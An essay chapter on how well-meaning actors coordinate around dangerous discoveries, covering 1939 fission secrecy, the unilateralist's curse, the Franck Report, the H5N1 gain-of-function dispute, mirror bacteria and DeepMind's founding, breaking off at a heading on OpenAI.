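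Real organisations also have difficulties that laboratory players do not. Their leaders change, as do the investors and governments those leaders answer to, so a reputation built by one set of people may not carry over to the next. They also cannot practise the catastrophe, whereas a student who trusted the wrong group lost less than a dollar and could try again a few minutes later. AI companies would have to learn whether to trust one another from smaller agreements, in which a broken promise does limited harm, but a rival may keep those promises only because the stakes are low.

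## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939–1945

In the spring of 1939, a few physicists who feared Nazi Germany tried to persuade laboratories in several countries to keep a discovery secret. They had only weeks, too little time to build trust through smaller agreements first. The attempt failed when a team in Paris, just as alarmed by Hitler, published its results. Six years later, two groups of physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb gave the American government opposite advice about using it, though both hoped to prevent future wars.

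### Szilard's request

At the end of 1938, scientists in Germany and Scandinavia discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, splits a uranium nucleus in two. If each split released more than one neutron, the new neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and now lived in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. Because he had patented his ideas, they also suspected he was after money.

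In January 1939 Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not a remote possibility if it means that you may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

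On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments." He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing, and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. The French now knew that they had a competitor, and had no reason to think he would wait for them. After weeks without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

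The Columbia physicists found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

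News of the French article reopened the argument. Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to join them, because they could read his results and he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

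While Pegram was making up his mind, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a detailed plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results secret, but went along with the plan.

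### Why the Paris group published

According to Weart, the French also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and expected industrial nuclear power much sooner. They were right about the kind of bomb physicists then had in mind, a mass of several tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating a large quantity of the rare form of uranium that powered the Hiroshima bomb, or discovered plutonium, which powered the Nagasaki bomb.

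Joliot also believed in open science. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway, and an American press release had wrongly announced that the Washington group had observed the same neutrons. Szilard cabled that the Washington results were harmless and that the group had promised to co-operate, but Joliot replied that he favored publishing now.

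Joliot gave Szilard a fuller explanation on 19 April. He accepted an agreement in principle, but said it would be effective only if it included every laboratory able to work on the question. This is how a player reasons in an assurance game. He added that others were already working on the problem, that newspapers had explained how much energy fission could release, and that these were his only reasons.

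Members of Joliot's group later recalled that they had also worried about losing credit to rivals and losing the money they needed to develop nuclear power. Self-interest therefore played some part, and Joliot left it out of his letter. But it probably doesn't explain the group's low estimate of the danger, because Fermi and Bohr shared that estimate and had nothing to gain from a French success.

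Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to Germany's education ministry and, separately, to its War Office. Weart concludes that the secrecy plan failed disastrously after coming "within an inch of success." Szilard was less gloomy that July, when he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense."

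### The unilateralist's curse

The most optimistic laboratory had decided for all the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this is likely to happen even when everybody means well. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result. Each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm, but has to estimate its value, and some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person's estimate is high enough.

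In their model, the step has a true value *V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each person's estimate is *V* plus an independent random error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose estimate is above 0 takes the step.

Let *V* be −1. One person will wrongly take the step if his error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.159. He holds back with a probability of 0.841, and all *N* people hold back with a probability of 0.841 multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

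1 − 0.841<sup>*N*</sup>.

This comes to 16 per cent for one person, 29 per cent for two, about 50 per cent for four, 82 per cent for ten and 97 per cent for twenty. None of these people is selfish, and none is biased towards action, since their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The bidder with the highest estimate of the item's value wins, and has therefore probably paid too much. As a group grows, its highest estimate moves further above the true value, even though its average estimate becomes more accurate.

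The physicists of 1939 do not fit the model perfectly. Their errors were not independent, because Fermi, Bohr and the French underestimated the danger for much the same reason: they were all thinking about natural uranium. When people share an error, adding more of them raises the chance of a mistake by less than the formula implies, but asking them for a second opinion also helps less. The people in the model also don't care what the others are likely to do, whereas Joliot did. He needed evidence that the other laboratories would hold back, but he could learn from Weisskopf's first cable only that the physicists who wrote the American papers had agreed to wait and that Weisskopf was asking the British for help.

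### Restraint without agreement

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who are acting for the common good and could each take a step alone. Each person should become less willing to act, by just enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. There are three ways to do this.

The simplest way for people with the same safety aims to avoid defeating each other is to share their information and reasoning, and hope to agree. This may be impossible when the information is dangerous. Szilard's letter asking Joliot to consider secrecy had to mention the bomb he wanted to keep secret.

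People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone, by asking what the step is probably worth if everybody else has looked at it and decided against it. In an example where harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, each of two people should act only if his estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. The threshold of 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four people takes a step worth −1 from 50 to 9 per cent, while the chance that at least one takes a step worth +1 falls only from almost 100 to 94 per cent.

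Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining how a vote would go. They summarise this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought." Fermi did this in March 1939, when he agreed to delay publishing although he still thought secrecy was wrong. Imagining a vote would have helped less in Paris, because the French didn't know how much support the secrecy plan had.

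The table applies the model to a group of five under different rules.

| Rule | Chance of taking a harmful step (value −1) | Chance of taking a beneficial step (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | over 99% |
| Only the tallest person may act | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act on the average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | under 0.1% | 42% |

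The bottom row shows the opposite case from the top one, in which any one person can block a step. The most pessimistic person then decides, and the group misses a beneficial step 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may come from an honest and unusually pessimistic estimate of what the resolution would do. Under the principle of conformity, people in such cases should be less willing to block.

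A vote also raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to take the step can vote, the vote excludes people who never acquired the ability because they thought the step was such a bad idea, as well as the people who would have to live with the result.

### Secrecy in 1940

American physicists eventually found a way to decide together whether to publish research on fission. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on the subject, but those in the United States continued. A government committee on uranium did almost nothing about this. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

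Szilard had already withheld one of his papers on nuclear reactors, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He recognised that this was a sacrifice for a young physicist who was not yet established, and suggested a special fund to compensate physicists in that position. When Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, Szilard asked them to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after Pegram took Szilard's side. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

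In June the *Physical Review* printed an article by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step in making plutonium. They had not seen that their work had anything to do with fission. Neither a vote nor a more cautious estimate of the danger would have helped, because they didn't realise there was a decision to make.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him all papers on fission before printing them. The committee would circulate the sensitive ones privately and hoped to publish them later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

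Breit's plan resembled Szilard's, which had failed a year earlier, but circumstances had changed. The German army was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan only six months before. Breit also had an official position, which Szilard had lacked, and he needed the consent of only a few editors, whereas Szilard had needed that of every laboratory in four countries.

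### Did withholding the graphite figure matter?

The case for this secrecy rests partly on the carbon measurement. A reactor like those planned in 1940 needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The options included graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. German scientists later concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it.

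In the usual account, the German physicist Walther Bothe mismeasured the diffusion length of neutrons in graphite, which indicates how far they spread through the material before it absorbs them. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, reports that he measured about 35 centimetres, when the correct value is about 50. Impurities such as boron may have caused the low result.

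Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They argue that Bothe was right about the graphite he had, which was too impure to use. They also note that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg and his closest collaborators became more willing over the years to blame Bothe, so the story comes partly from people who had their own failures to explain. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, a summary by EPJ H, the journal that published the study, explains that American manufacturers could make pure graphite from petroleum coke, while German graphite came from coal and contained more boron.

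If Park and colleagues are right, the secrecy probably mattered less than Weart thought, because a published number would not have made German graphite any purer. The Germans could still have learned from it that purer graphite was worth looking for. How much that would have helped depends on whether they could have obtained such graphite in wartime.

The secrecy also had a drawback. Halban and Kowarski escaped to Britain when France fell, and the British adopted their view that carbon was an unlikely choice. Publishing the American figure might have corrected their view as well.

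### When acting alone is right

Bostrom and colleagues themselves provide the strongest evidence against the principle of conformity. They admit that the world might not be better off if people had always followed it, because much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would do no good, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imaginary vote among them.

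Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, such as Thomas Austin's release of a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which started a plague. A wider electorate, including the public, might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. In the past, people may have been so deferential to authority that the curse usefully offset their deference. That last reply is plausible, but it means that nobody can apply the principle without first judging whether their own field has too much independence or too little.

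Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. Markets similarly depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for small risks of extreme harm, in badly regulated fields and with new technologies, and fission in 1939 met all three conditions.

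*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule against it would only slow progress. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but says that people there already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor. The events of 1939 count against both claims, because several of the world's best-informed physicists did not expect a bomb and a well-meaning team published its results.

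One reader of the post made a better point in reply. The curse concerns people who all want the common good, and many famous mavericks were surrounded by people who did not. Some of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so Ellsberg had little reason to defer to them. Joliot and Szilard, however, had good reason to take each other's judgement seriously. But before deferring, a person has to judge whether the others share his aims, which may be as hard as judging the danger.

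### Opposite advice in 1945

Szilard and Fermi were on opposite sides again in June 1945. By then both worked for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how the news led Szilard and other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory to write their own report under the physicist James Franck.

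Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that other countries would have nuclear weapons within ten years, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. Every country had reason to want it, they wrote, and "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way. They warned that a surprise attack with the bomb would horrify other countries and make them distrust any American offer to give it up. They recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before United Nations representatives.

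Five days later the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, made up of the physicists Fermi, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, answered the committee's request for advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel agreed that the first use should improve international relations. It also wanted the United States to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand. But it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and concluded that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

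They disagreed most about how other governments would react to the destruction of a city. Franck's group thought these governments would stop trusting the United States. The panel leaned towards colleagues who thought military use would improve the chances of peace. Compton explained why in a note he attached to the Franck Report, writing that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like. Governments could both fear another war and distrust the United States, so the question was whether the fear would help the chances of an agreement more than the distrust would hurt them.

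Agreement on that question might not have united the two groups, because their values only partly overlapped. The panel also felt an obligation to save American lives, and noted that supporters of direct use cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one particular weapon. Franck's group doubted that the first bombs would break Japanese resistance. It also had a fallback argument that did not depend on trust. Even if international control was impossible, the group argued, the United States should delay revealing the bomb so that the arms race would start later and America's lead would be longer.

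The physicists could not determine from physics how governments would react, and the panel said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, an account of the dispute, records that the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June. The committee had reached the same conclusion three weeks earlier, so the panel's advice may have made little difference.

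The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, about as soon as Franck's group had feared. It might have built one just as quickly after a demonstration on a barren island, so the timing does not prove the group right about trust. The group thought a demonstration would prevent a race only if an agreement followed it. They also insisted that any agreement would need effective controls, an issue that returned in later talks on inspections for a nuclear test ban.

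### Rotblat leaves the project

Franck and colleagues wrote that American scientists had begun work on the bomb mainly because they knew German scientists were working on one too. When they wrote this, Germany had already surrendered, but the American work was continuing.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had drawn the opposite conclusion and left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he too had realised in 1939 that fission could lead to an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues in Britain because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He later came to believe he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

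Rotblat left when his reason for joining had gone, which is good evidence that he had meant what he said. Those who stayed may have been sincere too, because by 1945 they had other reasons to continue. Some hoped to end the war with Japan. Franck's group stayed and tried to influence what the government did with the bomb. It also expected people to argue that the public would want a return on the money already spent, an argument that would have applied whatever Germany was doing.

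Bostrom et al. say that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project by confiding in his colleagues. This overstates his role, since Thomson had decided to warn the government months earlier, after reading the French results. Still, one physicist could help start a bomb project by talking, though he could not stop one by leaving, because others were there to carry on his work. The replaceability argument relies on this availability of substitutes.

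## Influenza research and the dispute over preventing pandemics

In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams of influenza researchers to hold back their results, much as Szilard had asked Joliot-Curie to do in 1939. This time the researchers agreed to stop for a while. But more than a decade later, scientists who all wanted to prevent pandemics were still arguing about whether anyone should do such experiments.

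### The experiments and the voluntary pause

H5N1 is a type of bird flu. In the early 2000s it killed over 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories wanted to know which genetic changes would let it spread between mammals, so that health agencies could watch for them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* names the team leaders as Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams. Each produced a virus that spread more easily between ferrets, which many researchers consider the best stand-in for humans in flu studies. Experiments that make a pathogen more harmful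 or more transmissible became known as gain-of-function research.

When the teams tried to publish, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises NIH, feared that the details would help someone build a weapon. In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in the research but defended its safety and importance. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they extended the pause and declared it over after a year. By then the board had accepted revised versions of both papers, and journals had published them.

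The pause is some evidence of the researchers' good faith, since they lost a year of work to it. But they had set its terms themselves, and they ended it when the conditions for resuming had, in the view of three leading flu researchers, "been met in some countries".

### Two plans for preventing a pandemic

Defenders of the experiments argued that H5N1 was already dangerous because it was circulating in birds, and every human infection gave it another chance to adapt. If health agencies knew which genetic changes to look for, they could cull infected flocks earlier and decide which strains to prepare vaccines against. Without the experiments, defenders said, people might learn about those changes only from an outbreak.

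Critics thought the experiments could start the pandemic that the researchers hoped to prevent. A virus that cannot spread between people causes only isolated deaths, but if it gains that ability, one infected laboratory worker might be enough to start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical research drawn up after the trial of Nazi doctors. On their reading, an experiment that endangers lives is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh the risks and no safer method can provide those benefits. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, notes that the critics therefore counted only the marginal benefit, meaning what the experiments would add to safer research.

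In July 2014, after accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 at American government laboratories came to light, each camp formed a group. The Cambridge Working Group, which included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called on scientists to curtail experiments that create new potential pandemic pathogens until their risks and benefits had been assessed objectively and quantitatively. Scientists for Science, whose signatories included Fouchier, replied that researchers could work on dangerous pathogens safely, and that such work was essential for understanding and preventing disease.

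### One calculation, two answers

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, estimated that one laboratory working for one year on a virulent, transmissible flu virus would cause, on average, between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths. In almost every year nobody would die, but very occasionally a pandemic would kill millions.

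Their estimate multiplies three things together:

- **The chance that a worker becomes infected.** American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years. This gives a chance of 0.2 per cent a year.
- **The chance that the infection spreads widely.** Epidemic models put this at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying by 0.2 per cent gives a chance of between 0.01 and roughly 0.1 per cent that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year.
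- **The number of deaths in a pandemic.** Nobody knows how lethal an H5N1 virus that spread between people would be. If 30 per cent of seven billion people caught it, a death rate of 1 per cent would kill 21 million and a rate of 60 per cent would kill about 1.3 billion.

These round numbers give a range close to the published one, from about 2,100 expected deaths (the lowest chance and the lower death toll) to about 1.3 million (the highest chance and the higher toll).

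Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He argued that other laboratories' records were a poor guide to the risk at his own, and estimated that a virus would escape from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Even if every escape killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year. The two sides' estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

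| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory considered | An average American one at biosafety level 3 | His own, with extra containment |
| Chance that a worker is infected | The rate recorded in the past | Far lower, because of special equipment and training |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5–60%, from epidemic models | Far lower, because of vaccination, antiviral drugs and isolation |
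| Danger of the virus to people | Spreads easily and may be as lethal as H5N1 in known human cases | Uncertain, because ferrets are not people |
| Yearly chance of a pandemic or escape | 0.01–0.1% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Most of the gap comes from the safeguards. If four safeguards each stop nine accidents in ten, and they fail independently, only one accident in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one accident in 100 defeats all of them at once, together they reduce the risk by a factor of only about 100, and adding more barely helps. One of the accidents revealed in 2014 was of this kind. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent another laboratory a sample of a milder bird flu without realising that H5N1 had contaminated it, so the laboratory had no reason to take special precautions against H5N1.

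In their reply to Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby defended using recorded infections rather than assumptions about how well safeguards work. Lynn Klotz, a scientist who studies laboratory accidents, argued in a published comment that Fouchier had greatly underestimated the risk.

The critics have the stronger argument. Fouchier's estimate of 1 in 33 billion is so low that even a small chance of error in his reasoning matters more than the estimate itself. If there is even a 1-in-1,000 chance that his reasoning is wrong and his laboratory is no safer than average, the risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his figure. Even if he is right about his own laboratory, others can repeat his work once he publishes it, and a single laboratory of average safety would account for nearly all the combined risk. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, with the added problem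 that the laboratory most likely to go ahead may also be one of the less careful.

But Fouchier had a good point about the virus itself. The ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that it would, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range falls to between 200 and 140,000 expected deaths. The death rate of H5N1 in people may also be lower than it looks, because doctors are less likely to notice mild cases. These corrections close only a small part of the gap.

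Fouchier and his critics disagreed about how many deaths the research was likely to cause, and neither side's case depended on valuing lives differently. Fouchier argued that there would almost certainly be none. If either side had accepted the other's figures, they would have had little left to argue about except the benefits.

### Why years of debate did not close the gap

Laboratory infections are rare, so a good safety record proves little. A laboratory with a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection each year has a 98 per cent chance of having none in a decade. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below one in a million a year, researchers would need about three million laboratory-years without an infection. The average that Lipsitch and Inglesby used is uncertain because it comes from only four infections.

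Better reporting would help. The current NIH biosafety guidelines apply only to research with genetic material that scientists have recombined or synthesised, but NIH (2026) has proposed extending them to natural pathogens that cause disease in people, and having institutions report any incident at the two highest containment levels on a standard form. This would give researchers better data on ordinary accidents, but it could not directly show the rate of an event that has never happened.

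The benefits matter just as much but were even harder to measure. Suppose that natural flu pandemics kill an average of 200,000 people a year over the long run. If the experiments cut that by 1 per cent, they would save 2,000 lives a year, enough to offset the deaths at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. At the high end, the experiments would kill more people than natural pandemics do, so no reduction in pandemic deaths could justify them. On Fouchier's estimate, almost any benefit would justify them.

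Critics doubted that the benefit was anywhere near 1 per cent. A mutation that helps one strain of virus to spread may have no effect in another, and health agencies often collect too few samples, too late, to act on a warning. Defenders could reply that knowing the warning signs makes it worth collecting more samples. Nobody could test either claim without waiting for a pandemic and then guessing what would have happened otherwise.

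Each side also had its own precedents. Critics pointed to 1977, when a flu virus almost identical to strains from the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world, probably after a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. They also cited laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and China who caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, after the 2003 epidemic had ended. Defenders could point to the flu pandemics of 1918 and 2009, which came from nature, and to decades of work with dangerous flu viruses in modern high-containment laboratories that had caused no known pandemic. Both sets of cases are real, but which better predicts the next accident depends on how much laboratories have improved, and that was also in dispute.

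Self-interest probably widened the gap. A ban threatened the grants and careers of those who did the experiments, while most critics had much less to lose. Fouchier was also judging his own laboratory, and people tend to think well of their own precautions. But he could have had this bias even if he were entirely sincere, and his willingness to pause in 2012 suggests that he cared about more than publishing. The critics had little to gain personally from a high estimate, but their figure could still be wrong.

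### From a funding pause to a ban

The US government changed its policy several times while the scientists argued. In October 2014 it paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and the related disease MERS. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the government lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them.

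Pausing had drawbacks of its own for people who thought the research would save lives. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 commentary, warned that a longer pause made it more likely that important work would not happen or would move elsewhere. If it moved to countries with weaker oversight, critics of the research would also be worse off.

The review framework did not satisfy the critics either. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish its reviews before the experiments began, require approval from senior officials and seek a common international approach. People who disagreed about the risk could still support these proposals, which concerned who should decide and how openly.

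On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH acted on it in June with its *Implementation Update* (2025). The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for such research by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such research until a new policy was ready.

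That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project might produce one of these outcomes, an independent body must first review it to confirm that it is not banned. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

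Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and said it rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Other specialists repeated the defenders' old argument, warning in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

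The wording could revive the original dispute. An experiment falls under the ban only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and the policy sets no minimum probability for them. A chance of one in a thousand and a chance of one in 33 billion would both qualify. The government adds in a footnote that reviewers should weigh the potential benefits for medicines and vaccines against the harm. Reviewers will therefore have to estimate the same quantities that Lipsitch and Fouchier could not agree on.

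The ban also covers only federally funded research. The U.S. Government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop privately funded work by American organisations. It also cannot forbid experiments in Rotterdam, though it can refuse to fund them.

The ban is not yet fully in operation. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says projects already flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. In the second half of November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes in research rules, still described those projects as paused.

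### Why mirror bacteria were easier

In December 2024, 38 scientists urged that nobody create mirror bacteria, and they met far less resistance than the critics of flu research had. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. No such organism exists. Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise one, and that the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.

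Some of the scientists who warned against making mirror cells had hoped to make them. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped. It is harder to accuse scientists of exaggerating a danger when they give up their own project because of it. The critics in the flu dispute were mostly asking other people to give up their research.

The timing also helped, because the authors thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, so few careers or grants depended on them. The advisory board had first considered the H5N1 papers after the experiments were finished, when the researchers already had results to defend. According to *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, the board had already approved a framework in 2007 for overseeing research that others could misuse, but no policy followed until the H5N1 papers prompted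 one almost five years later.

The main inputs to the calculation were also less open to dispute. Much of the expected benefit comes from individual mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down more slowly, and chemists can make those without making a living organism. Mirror bacteria themselves would therefore add little benefit. If an escape could harm much of life on Earth, that benefit doesn't justify the experiment whether the yearly chance of an escape is one in a thousand or one in a million. Flu researchers, by contrast, needed to agree on the chance of an escape before they could agree on what to do.

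The call has not yet had a hard test. The 38 scientists who signed it did so by choice, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many others would have refused. They could not bind anyone, although the American policy of 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the work the government will not fund. Scientists still have to decide how close to a mirror cell they may go, because some intermediate steps have uses of their own. A laboratory one step away, with a promising medical use in view, would have much more to lose by stopping than anyone did in 2024.

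## AI companies founded to make AI safe

Several of the people who worried earliest about artificial intelligence founded companies to build it, whereas Kate Adamala stopped working towards a mirror cell once she thought it too dangerous to make. The founders feared what would happen if someone else built AI first, and each new company gave the existing ones another rival to worry about.

### DeepMind and the single team

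Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. Legg had long thought building AGI was dangerous. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* quotes him in 2011 calling AI the "number 1 risk for this century". He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the idea "completely bonkers".

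Hassabis hoped to make AGI safe by gathering the best researchers into one team. He imagined them working in a secluded research centre, like the Manhattan Project physicists, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. With no competitor close behind, such a team could take the time to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers for the same reason in their 2013 race model.

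The plan could work only if other people trusted whoever ran the team. DeepMind needed more money than it could easily raise, and in 2014 Hassabis sold it to Google for about $500 million, on condition that Google set up an AI safety and ethics board. Elon Musk, an investor in DeepMind, had tried to buy it himself and turned against Hassabis when his bid failed. Musk also distrusted Google, whose co-founder Larry Page had told him that worrying about AI replacing humanity was "speciesist", or prejudiced in favour of one's own species.

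### OpenAI and the fear of Google

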